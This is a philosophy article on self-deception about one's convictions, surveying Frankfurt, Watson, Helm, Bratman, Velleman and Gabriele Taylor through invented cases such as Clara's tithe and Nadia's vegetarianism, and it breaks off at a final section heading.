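# Self-deception about one's convictions: believing that one holds a commitment without holding it

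## Having a commitment and believing that one has it

A person deceives herself about her convictions when she sincerely believes that she is committed to a cause, a principle or another person, but is not. The subject belongs to moral psychology and to the philosophy of self-knowledge, the study of how people know their own minds. When someone says that she is committed to her marriage or to telling the truth, her listeners may wonder whether she is lying, but they seldom consider that she might be sincere but mistaken.

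A person can be wrong about whether she has a commitment, because being committed and believing that one is committed are different states, and having the belief does not make it true. Some philosophers reject this and hold the authority thesis, that a person who believes she has an attitude does have it.

### What a commitment is

A commitment is a lasting stand for a person, project or principle, meant to guide conduct when one is tempted to act otherwise. Cheshire Calhoun, in *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009), defined it as an intention to engage with something together with "a preparedness to see to it that that intention to engage persists". Cross (2022), in *Aesthetic Commitments and Aesthetic Obligations*, quotes this definition and himself describes a commitment as having two layers, an intention to pursue an end and an intention to maintain the first intention when the desire fades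 or the pursuit gets harder. A couple make marriage vows, for example, knowing that both of them will change, perhaps in ways that leave them less willing to stay.

A bare intention is more fragile than a commitment. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, imagines someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason. She intends to doodle and would resume after telling someone the time, but she would stop for almost any reason to do something else, such as talking to a pleasant neighbour who walks in. Suppose instead that the neighbour is obnoxious, and she keeps doodling to avoid his notice. If her husband now suggests leaving to run an errand, she asks him to wait because she has endorsed a reason for doodling, though a minute earlier she would have stopped at once. Alonso takes commitment to involve both the intention and the endorsement, and so to survive some new reasons that would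 end a mere intention.

Much of an intention or a commitment consists of dispositions, which are tendencies to act, feel or reason in a certain way in suitable circumstances. A man who is afraid of dogs has this tendency all day, though it shows only when a dog comes near. Someone committed to writing a book tends to keep her mornings free for it and not to reconsider whether to write it, and she has these tendencies even while she is asleep or on holiday. A person can be wrong about whether she has such tendencies, because she cannot tell what she would do on a bad morning next winter just by examining her present state of mind.

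A commitment does not require enthusiasm. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the example of a middle-aged man who is committed to his morning calisthenics even though he has no desire to exercise. Enthusiasm, or the lack of it, is therefore poor evidence of whether someone has a commitment.

A conviction is a commitment whose object is a moral, political or religious claim. von Eschenbach (2012), in *Integrity, Commitment, and a Coherent Self*, discusses a case that Bernard Williams invented, in which George, a chemist who strongly opposes biological warfare, receives an offer of work on biological weapons that would support his family. Von Eschenbach asks more of George's convictions than intellectual assent; George must be willing to act from them when the occasion comes. Plenty of people agree that such weapons are wrong. George's agreement amounts to a conviction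 if it has some hold on what he does about the job. (What makes a stand of this kind his own, so that it speaks for him, is the question that theories of identification try to answer.)

Golden (2019), in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, reports that Calhoun distinguishes commitments by their objects. Substantive commitments, such as those to a marriage, a career in medicine or a novel ten years in the writing, shape a life or answer the question of what it is about. Normative commitments are to particular values and practical principles, such as honesty and fairness. Golden adds that the two can mix, as they do in a judge whose life is largely about being fair. *The Conditions and Possibility of Commitment*, a dissertation on moral realism, uses "substantive" differently from Calhoun, contrasting substantive commitments with "intention-like" ones.

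A person can probably be wrong about her commitments more easily when they are rarely tested. Writing a novel takes hours most weeks, so someone who never works on hers has to overlook a lot to think she is committed to it. Honesty is tested mainly when a person would gain by lying, and someone who has rarely been in that position can go for years without finding out how committed to honesty she is.

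### Beliefs about one's own commitments

A second-order belief is a belief about one's own attitudes. A man's belief that his colleague is honest is about her, but his belief that he trusts her is about himself. If he locks his desk whenever she is in the room, that is some reason to think he doesn't trust her. A self-ascription is any belief or statement by which a person credits herself with an attitude or a commitment, such as "I care more about my friends than about money", whether spoken or only thought. An avowal is a first-person statement of an attitude, such as "I want to go home" or "I am committed to honesty". Someone who sincerely avows an attitude believes that she has it, though she may be wrong, whereas a liar doesn't believe that she has the attitude she avows.

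Chang argues that a commitment is not a belief of any kind. She rejects the idea that being committed to someone, say Harry, consists in believing that one's relationship with him has special value. People can become committed to Harry by deciding to, but nobody can come to believe something just by deciding to, even if offered a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Chang also points out that two people in the same situation, with the same evidence, might both be rational although one commits and the other doesn't, while it is hard to see how that evidence could entitle them to differ about the value of the relationship. Finally, a commitment to Harry gives a person special reasons, for instance to give him a kidney, and a false belief seems unable to create such a reason.

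These arguments concern beliefs about value, but Chang's point about deciding also applies to the belief that one is committed, since nobody can adopt that belief at will either. The point does not refute the authority thesis, because two distinct states might still always occur together. But if the commitment and the belief are distinct, anyone who thinks that the belief guarantees the commitment has to explain why.

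In one sense of the word "committed", a person can become committed by saying that they are. If Jack promises to meet Jill for lunch and she accepts, he is committed to meeting her whatever he thinks or feels, because he now has an obligation. Chang calls this a moral commitment and distinguishes it from an internal commitment, which a person makes alone, such as resolving that Jill is "the one". Jack can promise with complete sincerity to love and cherish Jill without making the internal commitment. He then owes her what he promised, though in Chang's view the promise is hollow.

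Robert Pippin, whose work Golden discusses, similarly distinguishes thin commitments from deep ones. A voter takes on a thin commitment, the obligation not to vote twice, by taking part in an election, whether or not she consciously acknowledges it. A deep commitment concerns what voting means to her, and Golden connects it with her readiness to give up other things she values. A person can wrongly believe that she has the internal stand, but when she sincerely promises, she can hardly be deceiving herself about having an obligation, since the promise creates it.

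### Four combinations

Since a person may be committed or not, and may believe that she is or not, there are four cases.

| | Believes that he or she is committed | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | *Committed and aware of it.* A man does his morning exercises on days when he has no wish to, and knows this about himself. | *Committed and unaware.* A woman's plans have come to turn on her partner, and she has not noticed. |
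| **Not committed** | *Uncommitted but believing oneself committed.* A man thinks himself committed to honesty and has no settled stand against lying when a lie would pay. | *Uncommitted and aware.* A donor gives when an appeal moves him, and says that he follows no rule. |

Chang gives the example of a woman who is unaware of her commitment. After she has lived with Harry for a few years, more and more of her long-term plans involve him, his interests matter more to her than they did, and she would offer him a kidney if he needed one. She has resolved that he is the one, though never consciously or deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Integrity* also allows for implicit and unself-conscious commitments. Cross, borrowing from Nancy Schauber, describes passive commitments, which people find themselves in because of what they believe or care about, without having made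 any judgement to enter them. If such cases are possible, a person can have a commitment without believing that they have it.

The donor with no rule is not necessarily at fault. According to Tiberius's (2018) review, Calhoun's later book *Doing Valuable Time* concludes that living by long commitments or by provisional plans is a matter of "normative style". Someone who keeps her plans provisional may even sacrifice less of what is meaningful to her now. The self-deceived person, unlike such people, has a false picture of herself, and this false picture (the lower left-hand cell of the table) is what needs explaining.

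Some cases are hard to classify. Calhoun discusses Laura Brown, a depressed wife and mother in Michael Cunningham's novel *The Hours*. The values of marriage and motherhood no longer move Laura, although there is no other life she would rather have. Calhoun holds that these values are still Laura's own and that she has become estranged from them. Tiberius's account of valuing implies that someone in this state does not fully value these things, though she grants that Calhoun's reading is a worthy alternative. If the same goes for commitments, Laura's belief that she is committed to her family could be true on Calhoun's reading and at best partly true on Tiberius's.

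### Clara's tenth

Clara, an invented example, sincerely says that she is committed to giving away a tenth of her pay every month. In the last 60 months she has done so six times and otherwise given nothing. If her pay was steady, she has given away 1% of it. In Calhoun's terms, she claims a normative commitment, to a practical principle about money. It would also be substantive if she had built her working life around what she could give.

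One of several possible explanations is that Clara is lying to look generous, and a stranger who had only her words and her bank statements might suspect this. The example rules it out by stipulating that she means what she says, which no one can do for a real neighbour.

She may be weak-willed. In that case she is right that she is committed, but on most paydays she gives in to temptation against her own decision. Cross, writing about people who resolve to work through demanding films and are drawn away by easier ones, remarks that weakness of will does not undermine our ability to form commitments. It is harder to say whether a commitment can survive 54 lapses in 60 months. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists weakness of will, cowardice, ignorance and self-deception among the ways people fail to act on their core commitments, and a person can fail in these ways only if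 she has the commitment.

She may have changed her mind. Perhaps she took on the commitment five years ago, kept to it for half a year and then gave it up without admitting it to herself. Her belief that she has the commitment would then have been true at first but would now be false.

She may have made an honest mistake. If the bank dropped her monthly payment without her noticing, she is wrong about her record but could be as committed as she thinks. If she approves of giving a tenth and mistakes her approval for a commitment, she is wrong about herself. She could make this second mistake without any motive, and a friend might clear it up by explaining the difference.

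Clara may instead be deceiving herself. She believes that she is committed when she is not, and her wish to be that sort of person helps sustain the belief despite bank statements that she could read at any time. She cannot find out which diagnosis is right by checking whether she means what she says, because she means it under every diagnosis except lying.

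## What it takes to identify with a commitment

People have desires that they do not regard as their own. Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, imagines having a sudden desire to kill his son, whom he loves. The desire revolts him, and he does whatever he can to keep it from affecting his conduct. Frankfurt denies that it gives him even a weak reason to act on it. He has the desire but does not identify with it. Identification is the relation that makes a desire or value a person's own.

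The father in this example is right to disown his desire, but other people may be wrong to regard a desire as their own. Clara, for instance, may well feel a wish to give away a tenth of her pay, yet she may not identify with it. If a commitment has to be a person's own, anyone who wrongly thinks she identifies with a cause is also wrong to think she is committed to it.

What such a person is wrong about depends on what identification is. Frankfurt gave several answers between 1971 and 2004, and other philosophers developed rival accounts, partly in response to him. Gabriele Taylor also uses the idea in her account of integrity. Another invented case will help compare these accounts. Nadia sincerely says she is committed to not eating meat. She often wants to avoid it because of how farms treat animals, but she also often wants a steak.

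### Second-order volitions

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt explains identification in terms of desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as Nadia's desire to eat a steak. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Nadia has one if she wants her concern for animals to determine what she eats.

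Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When the craving leads him to take the drug, he still identifies with the desire to refrain. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on.

Another of Frankfurt's examples shows how Nadia could misread herself. A physician who treats addicts wants to feel a desire for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he does not want that desire to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Nadia may similarly want to feel more for animals, because she admires people who do, without wanting the feeling to change what she eats. If she mistakes this desire for a second-order volition, she will believe that she identifies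 with her concern for animals when she only wishes she had more of it.

Frankfurt allowed from the start that a person can want something without being aware of it, or while deceiving herself into believing that she does not want it, and he added in a footnote that the same goes for second-order desires. These people overlook or deny a desire they have, whereas Nadia would be crediting herself with one she lacks. But he also said, more generally, that people may be mistaken about their desires.

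Nadia's eating habits would prove little about whether she identifies with her commitment to avoid meat. The unwilling addict may take the drug every day and still identify with the desire to refrain, so Nadia could eat steak every week and still be right that she holds the commitment.

### The regress objection

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order volition should have the authority to represent where a person stands, since it is only another desire. Suppose that Nadia comes from a family of butchers. She wants her concern for animals to determine what she eats, but out of loyalty to her family she also wants her appetite for steak to determine it. Her second-order desires now conflict, as her first-order desires already did. If she doesn't care which second-order desire wins, she is a wanton about them. A third-order desire about which one should win would raise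 the same question, and so would a desire of any higher order.

Frankfurt acknowledged that nothing stops a person from forming desires of ever higher orders except common sense and, perhaps, "a saving fatigue". But he thought she could stop without being arbitrary if she identified decisively with a first-order desire, because her commitment would then "resound" through all the higher orders. Watson found this reply unhelpful. If being decisive just means refusing to ask further questions, stopping is still arbitrary. If it means something more, then the idea of a decisive commitment explains identification, and the orders of desire are secondary. Sakovich (2016), in *The Duty to Truthfulness*, gives an example of a bad way to stop, in which a man settles on a desire only because thinking about what he wants has begun to bore him. He may not be satisfied with the desire he ends up acting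 on.

The objection also means that Nadia could have the second-order volition and still be wrong to think that she identifies with it. Perhaps she picked it up from a former boyfriend and would not mind losing it.

### Decision

Frankfurt's next answer, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, was that a person makes a desire her own by deciding. Richard Holton's lecture notes *Identification* (2009) explain Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic. Someone adding up figures checks the total repeatedly until he decides that it is right and that more checking is not worth the trouble. Because he expects any accurate check to give the same result, his decision to stop is not arbitrary. A person with conflicting desires can likewise decide to embrace one and reject the other. The rejected desire becomes an "outlaw", which may still trouble her but which she no longer counts among her reasons.

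Nadia will usually know whether she has made a decision, and may remember the day she made it, but she can be wrong about whether it was wholehearted, that is, made without reservation. Frankfurt wrote that it is unlikely to be obvious "whether a decision which the agent intends to be wholehearted is actually so". Nadia may have resolved never to eat meat again while assuming, without ever putting it into words, that her grandmother's Sunday roast did not count, in which case she would discover the reservation when the roast was served.

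The comparison with arithmetic supports this. A man who stops checking his sum because he is confident in it is predicting what further checks would show. The total may still be wrong, because he may have made the same slip each time.

Holton raises two doubts about the decision account. He asks whether identification requires a person to expect never to revise her decision, since people seem able to make up their minds while admitting that they might reconsider. He also points out that decisions need not make a person consistent. Someone might decide in favour of family over career, career over friends, and friends over family. Each decision could seem final on its own, and she would discover the conflict only when family, career and friends all competed for the same weekend.

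### Satisfaction

In his later essay *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt no longer thought that a person could end inner conflict by an act of will. He held that she identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Bennett Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, quotes his definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole mind, "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". This definition was meant to end the regress. If satisfaction were another attitude, Watson could ask whether the person identified with it, but the mere absence of a wish to change gives her nothing to identify with.

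Frankfurt added, in a passage Sakovich quotes, that the absence of restlessness must come from the person's "understanding and evaluation of how things are with him". Someone who has never thought about her desires may be free of restlessness, but she is not satisfied in Frankfurt's sense.

Nadia can hardly confirm by introspection that she is satisfied. She would have to know that no part of her is inclined to change her stand on meat, and looking inward on a calm evening can't establish that, because a tendency to resist may show itself only when a waiter brings the menu. She may also be calm because she avoids thinking about the issue. Then her calm does not come from understanding how things are with her, and by Frankfurt's condition she does not identify with her concern for animals, however settled she feels.

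Sakovich uses the same condition to argue that people cannot identify with a desire unless they are honest with themselves. He grants, though, that honesty does not guarantee accuracy. A man who withdraws a banknote from a cash machine and buys a film ticket with it acts honestly even if the note is counterfeit. Nadia could likewise evaluate herself honestly and be wrong.

The satisfaction account makes it too hard, in one respect, to be wrong about what one identifies with. Helm describes a person who has a second-order desire to help the victims of a distant famine and no desires that conflict with it. She wholeheartedly endorses helping them, but this does not mean that she cares about them. If endorsement and satisfaction are enough for identification, she is right to say that she identifies with the desire to help, even if she feels nothing when she hears news of the famine. Many people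 who overrate their own convictions may be in her position, with no desires that conflict with the cause because they have never had to do anything for it.

### Caring over time

Frankfurt can use the idea of caring to deal with people like this. He had been writing about caring since the early 1980s, and it became the centre of his later work. T. M. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, observes that Frankfurt's interest shifted over 25 years from what makes people morally responsible for acting on a desire to what makes for psychic health. In the lectures published in 2005, Frankfurt gives the example of a person who is entirely willing to act on a desire to flick away a crumb. She may feel no inner conflict, yet the crumb does not matter to her, and she would not miss the desire if it vanished.

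Caring about something includes wanting to go on wanting it. A person who cares feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and she usually tries to refresh it when it begins to fade. Frankfurt says that caring involves a commitment to the desire, and his description is close to Calhoun's definition of commitment. A person who cares looks ahead, whereas a desire alone has "no inherent persistence", in Frankfurt's phrase, which B. Scot Rousse quotes in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*.

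If Nadia falsely believes that she cares about animals, she must be wrong about what she would do if her concern for them began to fade. Suppose that over a summer abroad she stopped thinking about farms. If she cares, she would probably notice this with some discomfort and do something about it, perhaps by rereading the books that first persuaded her. If she doesn't care, the concern could fade without her noticing, and she might go on describing herself as committed for years.

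Frankfurt said that "it is not so easy for people to know what they really care about" and that "we often get ourselves wrong". He thought this was because our motives and dispositions are hard to make out, and because we cannot be sure how we will behave when something is at stake. He considered the will as real as anything outside us, and held that the truth about it "does not depend upon what we think it is", or on what we wish it were.

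Frankfurt's first account allowed for error, but his later ones leave more room for it. A second-order volition is something a person has now, and she can at least try to find it by asking herself what she wants. Whether she decided wholeheartedly depends partly on reservations she has not yet encountered. Whether she is satisfied depends on her whole mind, including parts she does not notice when she examines it, and whether she cares depends also on what she would do in the future. Satisfaction is an exception in one way, since a person can be satisfied simply because nothing has ever disturbed her.

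### The mother who cannot give up her child

People sometimes find out what they care about by discovering that they cannot do something. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt imagines a mother who thinks hard about her situation, concludes that it would be best to give her child up for adoption, and decides to do it. When the moment comes, she finds that she cannot bring herself to hand the child over, even though she has not reconsidered or found a flaw in her reasoning.

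Frankfurt calls this a volitional necessity. The mother knows how to give up the child and is physically able to, but she can't will it. Sakovich quotes his comparison with Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other. Luther was able to recant in the ordinary sense but lacked the will. In another version of the example, the mother is tempted to abandon her child and finds that she can't. Frankfurt thinks that duty probably has little to do with it, and that she is stopped by how she cares about the child and about herself as its mother.

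The mother who decided on adoption learns that her decision did not settle what she cared about. She had decided, and she may have been right that adoption was best, but she underrated her attachment to the child and wrongly thought she could go through with it. Of the four combinations described earlier, she fits the one in which a person is committed and unaware of it.

The opposite discovery is less dramatic. A man who has always said that he could never betray a friend is offered a promotion for doing so and finds that he can, without much difficulty. He was wrong to think that there was a limit to what he could will. Unlike the mother, he meets no obstacle, so he need not notice his mistake. He can tell himself that the case was exceptional and keep his old opinion of himself.

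Being unable to do something does not always show that one cares. A man with a phobia of flying may be unable to board a plane without caring about staying on the ground. Frankfurt separates volitional necessities from compulsions and addictions by the person's attitude to them. An addict gives in to his craving unwillingly, while the mother endorses her inability and does not want to lose it. Watson describes a woman who was brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, and who remains averse to it although she no longer sees any justification for staying married. If the mother's inability is like that, she has discovered how strongly her upbringing affects her, not what she cares about. To tell the difference, she has to ask whether she accepts the inability as her own, and she could be wrong about this too.

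Frankfurt's description of love makes the contrast sharper than it usually is in life. He stipulates that the lover is never ambivalent, and says he does this to keep the discussion simple. He concedes that people are generally so divided that often we can say only that part of them loves something and part of them does not. A mother like the one in his example might endorse her inability in the evening and resent it the next morning.

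Never having found an action unthinkable also doesn't show that Nadia is uncommitted. Frankfurt argued that people need limits of this kind on what they can care about, since their choices would otherwise be arbitrary. John Davenport's *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this and argues that people can form cares autonomously without first discovering such limits. If Davenport is right, Nadia could be committed to avoiding meat even though she knows she could bring herself to eat it under enough pressure.

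### Valuing

Watson's own account starts with judgements about what is worth doing. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees no value in hurting him. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values make up the standpoint from which she judges the world. She can reject some of them, but only from the standpoint of others.

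On this view, Nadia is mistaken if she would not put forward the principle she states under those conditions. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she thinks something worth pursuing only while she wants it. Nadia may be sure that meat is indefensible only in the hour after a film about slaughterhouses. She may also be mistaken if her principle never inclines her to act in the appropriate circumstances, which Watson says would count against the claim that a person holds a value. A person's values must strongly influence what moves her to act, although she need not always act on them.

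This account is of limited use to someone trying to find out whether she is deceiving herself. Nadia can list her values by asking what she would say in a moment free of self-deception, but she first has to know which moments those are. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the related objection that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values, unless people have some reason to believe that they can evaluate themselves correctly.

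Frankfurt raises a more fundamental objection, that people acknowledge the value of many things in which they reasonably take no interest, because those things have no place in their lives. Someone can think that medical research is more valuable than anything she does and still not care about it. If he is right, Nadia could judge in her calmest moments that a good life excludes meat, and still be wrong to take this judgement for a commitment of her own.

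### Treating a desire as a reason

Michael Bratman, known for his work on intention and planning, holds that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as a reason when reasoning about what to do and is satisfied with that decision. She is satisfied if the decision does not conflict with her other standing decisions and policies about what to count as a reason. Holton thinks that Frankfurt's appeal to decisions already looks more like Bratman's model than Thomas Hobbes's older one.

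Nadia's self-ascription would then be false if she does not let her concern for animals count when she plans. She might book restaurants, write shopping lists and accept invitations without considering it, and remember it only when someone asks about her principles. Or she might have a policy of giving it weight but also a firmer, conflicting policy of never letting food inconvenience her friends, and not have thought to compare the two. Either mistake would be fairly easy to detect, because it would show in her ordinary plans, many of which she makes consciously or writes down.

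Scanlon describes a case that does not fit easily with any account based on policies. A husband has no doubt that his wife's feelings and interests matter to him, but when he makes plans with other people, her interests do not occur to him unprompted. He knows this, so he makes a habit of asking himself how she would feel before he agrees to anything. Bratman can say that the husband identifies with his concern for her, since he reliably treats her interests as reasons. Scanlon points out that what people take to be a reason also shows in what they notice and feel without thinking. He thinks the wife can reasonably regret that her husband needs the reminders.

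If this husband told his wife that her interests mattered to him, he would be right about his policy but wrong if he meant that concern for them came naturally to him. Scanlon thinks that spontaneous responses count for more in love and friendship than in morality between strangers, where being decent is expected to involve controlling one's first reactions. A lack of spontaneous concern might therefore count more against a claim to be committed to one's wife than against a claim to be committed to treating strangers fairly.

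### Patterns of emotion

Helm argues that to care about something is to respond to it with a range of emotions and desires that fit together. Someone who cares about a goal wants to reach it, fears for it when something threatens it, hopes when it comes within reach, and gets angry with people who stand in the way. The pattern has to include what she would feel in other circumstances as well as what she has felt so far. A single emotion doesn't amount to caring, and may even be out of character.

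Helm's main example is Martin, an executive who works long hours and finds spending time with his wife and children a chore. He misses his son's school play and his daughter's football matches. Remembering how much his own father meant to him, he realizes that his family life is slipping away, but he feels no great loss. He resolves to care more. Helm says Martin does not yet care about his daughter's football, and will care only when he looks forward to the matches, worries about late goals by the other side and is disappointed if he can't go. He can start by acting as if he had these feelings, in the hope that habit will eventually make them real.

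Martin knows that he does not yet care. A man in the same position could easily believe that he did, because he approves of devoted fathers and has resolved to be one. He would be wrong about a pattern in his feelings over many occasions. He felt relief when his secretary told him that a meeting clashed with the match, and when his daughter's team lost, he had to ask her the score. He could not see the pattern by introspecting at any single moment, though his wife could probably list the occasions.

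Helm distinguishes caring from valuing, which he thinks involves caring about what one cares about. A person who values courage feels proud when she acts bravely and ashamed when she fails to. Usually these feelings match what she would say she values. But people can also arrive at values by deliberation, and Helm thinks these two sources, emotion and deliberation, help explain how self-deception is possible. For example, Nadia may conclude after much thought that cruelty to animals matters enormously, yet feel no shame when she orders steak and no pride when she doesn't.

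A person can doubt a commitment and still hold it. Helm mentions a spurned parent who wishes he cared less about his child. The parent questions his own feelings, so he is not wholehearted, but he still cares. A person can also care about something without ever having decided to. A housewife of the 1950s might have taken great pride in running her home well without ever asking herself whether she wanted to run one.

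Helm's account is harder to apply to people whose feelings have dulled. The depressed Laura Brown, whose values are still her own on Calhoun's reading, might not show the pattern of feeling it requires. Chang's unenthusiastic exerciser fits more easily, since he might be annoyed at missing a morning. Helm's test seems better suited to love of particular people, where feeling is much of what the loved person hopes for, than to a principle that someone keeps to even when they feel little about it.

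### The wish to be undivided

In *Identification and Identity*, J. David Velleman (2005) doubts that wholeheartedness is the ideal Frankfurt takes it to be. He discusses Sigmund Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The Rat Man could not accept the hatred as his own and repressed it, and he suffered from obsessive fears that harm would come to his father. In Velleman's reading, he became ill because he tried to keep the hatred out of himself, not because he had mixed feelings. This looks rather like what Frankfurt recommends doing with an unwelcome desire. Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to us because we wish we could get rid of our conflicting feelings so easily.

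If he is right, a person's belief that she is wholehearted deserves some suspicion, since she has a motive to hold it whether or not it is true. Nadia would like to be someone who does not really want steak. She can partly achieve this by calling the appetite an outlaw and no longer counting it as hers, even though it still determines what she eats.

Frankfurt can reply that by his own definition the Rat Man is not wholehearted, because his hatred is still active and there is still much resistance in his mind. A person can want to be undivided without being so, and Frankfurt came to insist that nobody can become undivided just by willing it. Velleman's explanation of why the ideal attracts people also leaves open whether the ideal is a good one, since people may wish for health because they are ill, and health is still worth having.

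The reply is incomplete, because Frankfurt also says that people can dissociate themselves from unacceptable desires by repressing them, in a "psychic immune response" that can operate without their awareness. If a person can disown a desire without knowing that she has done so, she may also not know which desire she has disowned, and it could still affect her conduct while she explains that conduct in some other way. Nadia, for example, might order the steak and explain that she was only being polite to her host.

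## Sincere people who are not committed: Gabriele Taylor's argument

Frankfurt and his critics asked what makes a desire or value a person's own. Gabriele Taylor (1981) began instead with people who are not true to their commitments and asked what is missing in each case. Her paper appeared in the symposium *Integrity*, with a reply by Raimond Gaita. Taylor thinks that a person of integrity keeps his self "intact", so that the different parts of his life fit together. Before defending that idea, she describes several characters who lack integrity, some of whom sincerely but wrongly believe that they hold certain commitments.

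### What Taylor requires of a committed person

Taylor thinks that being committed at all requires being true to the commitment to some extent. She therefore rejects the view that a person first has a commitment and then either lives up to it or doesn't. On her account, a man who has never done anything for his cause is not committed to it.

A committed person also acts for the right sort of reason. Someone committed to scholarship goes to the library because it will help to produce a work of scholarship. If he goes so that his neighbours will see him carrying books, the trip does not count as acting on that commitment. Taylor adds that a commitment to scholarship gives a person reason to bring scholarship about, not just to become a scholar himself. By that standard, a man who cares only about being a scholar is not committed to scholarship, even if he works long hours.

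He must act on such reasons with some consistency, and he cannot drop the commitment just because he feels like it. Taylor allows that people of integrity can change their minds, but only if they see a reason to. Their commitments also affect other parts of their lives. She discusses George, the chemist who opposes biological warfare, and argues that his opposition must be part of wider views about how to treat people, which would show in how he brings up his children.

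Taylor says that a weak-willed person has commitments, although he does not act on them consistently enough. Unlike people who have no commitment, he knows that he is failing. Consistent action therefore can't be strictly necessary for commitment. Taylor's view makes better sense if a committed person either acts on the reasons his commitment gives him or recognizes, when he doesn't, that he has fallen short by his own standard.

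### Acting so as to appear committed

Victor, an invented shopkeeper, belongs to a conservation trust because his customers admire it. He works out what a keen conservationist would do and does it only if somebody will notice, so he stays at home when nobody else is coming. Taylor would call him a hypocrite. He may have an excellent attendance record, but his reason for clearing the pond is never that it needs clearing.

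Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues that a deceiver can make sense of what he is doing from the point of view of a co-conspirator, real or imagined. Victor's wife could be that co-conspirator. He would talk about newts if a customer challenged him, but he could tell her the truth. Someone who sincerely believes he is committed has no such secret to share, even if he is wrong.

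Victor doesn't believe that he is committed, so his case is not evidence that such a belief can be false. But it shows that a record of doing the right things is not enough for commitment, because a person can do them for reasons unrelated to the cause.

### Shallow sincerity

Taylor borrows the term "shallowly sincere" from Herbert Fingarette's book *Self-Deception*. She applies it to two kinds of people who mean what they say at the time without being committed to it.

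Some sincere people speak on impulse. Suppose Owen hears a moving talk about a hospice and tells the organizer that he will visit every Sunday. He goes once, because he is sorry for people who are dying alone, and a month later he has forgotten about it. His reason for going was the right sort, but he did not act on it consistently. He also had no reason for stopping, such as a belief that the visits did no good or that his children needed him on Sundays. If the organizer challenged him, Owen could still truthfully answer that he had meant what he said.

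Others adopt the views of the people they are with. On Fridays Ruth drinks with friends from her union and says that strikes are the only thing employers understand. On Sundays she has lunch with her father-in-law, who owns a factory, and says that strikes ruin everybody. She is equally sincere both times. She has no reason for changing her mind, since only the company has changed. Her father-in-law's arguments could give her a reason, but only if she still remembered them the following Friday. If someone repeated her Friday remarks to her at lunch, she would say that she had got carried away and that this was what she really thought, and the next Friday she would say the same about her remarks at lunch.

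Taylor says that the shallowly sincere person shows "a total lack of self-knowledge", because everyone can see the evidence against him. This is true of Owen if he has a long history of forgotten enthusiasms, but if the hospice is his first, he has no record to overlook and has made a mistake anyone might make. Ruth's friends may not be able to see the evidence about her if they only meet her on Fridays.

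von Eschenbach extends the term to a person with an isolated commitment. He writes that if George's opposition to biological warfare had no connection with his other values, George would be shallowly sincere. This goes beyond Taylor's description. A chemist might refuse weapons work for forty years, at some cost to himself, without ever asking what his refusal implied about anything else. He would be unreflective, but he would have little in common with Owen.

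### Mr Casaubon

Taylor regards self-deception as the fundamental way of lacking integrity, and her main example is Mr Casaubon in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Casaubon has built his life around a great work of scholarship, and both he and his neighbours think he is wholly devoted to it. But he avoids other scholars and does not read their writings. He refuses to learn German, so he never finds out how much of his work German scholars have already done. In Taylor's reading, he marries Dorothea because he needs someone to support his picture of himself.

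Casaubon is persistent, unlike Owen, but he lacks the right reasons. He believes he is acting for the sake of scholarship, but other reasons move him. A scholar who heard that foreign writers had covered his subject would want to read them, if only to avoid wasting more years. Casaubon avoids them because they might show him that his work is worthless.

For Taylor, Casaubon's trouble goes beyond failing to behave like a scholar, since most people don't behave like scholars and are none the worse for it. He behaves like one in a distorted way because he thinks he is one. She concludes that he both identifies and does not identify with being a scholar. He identifies with it in his wishful thinking, but his actions express something else.

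Casaubon would have a better answer to a challenge than Owen or Ruth. He might say that he needs quiet in order to finish, or that life is too short to learn another language. These can be good reasons, and real scholars sometimes give them. They are suspicious in his case because they all keep him from making the same discovery.

He shares something with all the other characters. Like Victor he misleads people about himself, though he does not set out to. Like Owen and Ruth he is blind to the evidence. Like the weak-willed person he acts on reasons that he would himself consider insufficient if he thought clearly about them. (How anyone keeps this up for years is a question for theories of self-deception.)

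One could object that Casaubon is committed to scholarship but lacks courage. Taylor describes the weak-willed person as a moral coward who still has his commitments. She would have to answer that a coward, unlike Casaubon, knows what he is avoiding. But Eliot gives Casaubon private doubts about his work, so he may know more than Taylor allows, and to that extent he may be committed to scholarship but afraid.

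### The argument in steps

Taylor does not number her premises. With the allowance for weakness of will, her argument is roughly this:

1. A person is committed to something only if she acts with some consistency on the reasons it gives her, or recognizes that she is failing when she does not.
2. A person is committed to something only if she would not give it up without seeing a reason to.
3. To say sincerely that she is committed, she need only believe it when she says it.
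4. A person can believe that she is committed at a time when she does not meet the conditions in premises 1 and 2.
5. Therefore a person can sincerely believe that she is committed when she is not.

Casaubon, Owen and Ruth support premise 4. One real person like any of them would be enough to establish it, and most readers can probably think of someone like Owen. None of the premises involves integrity or the intact self, so someone could accept all of them and reject the rest of Taylor's theory. A defender of the authority thesis has to deny one of the conditions on commitment or argue that Owen never really believed he was committed to the visits.

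### Can a commitment last three days?

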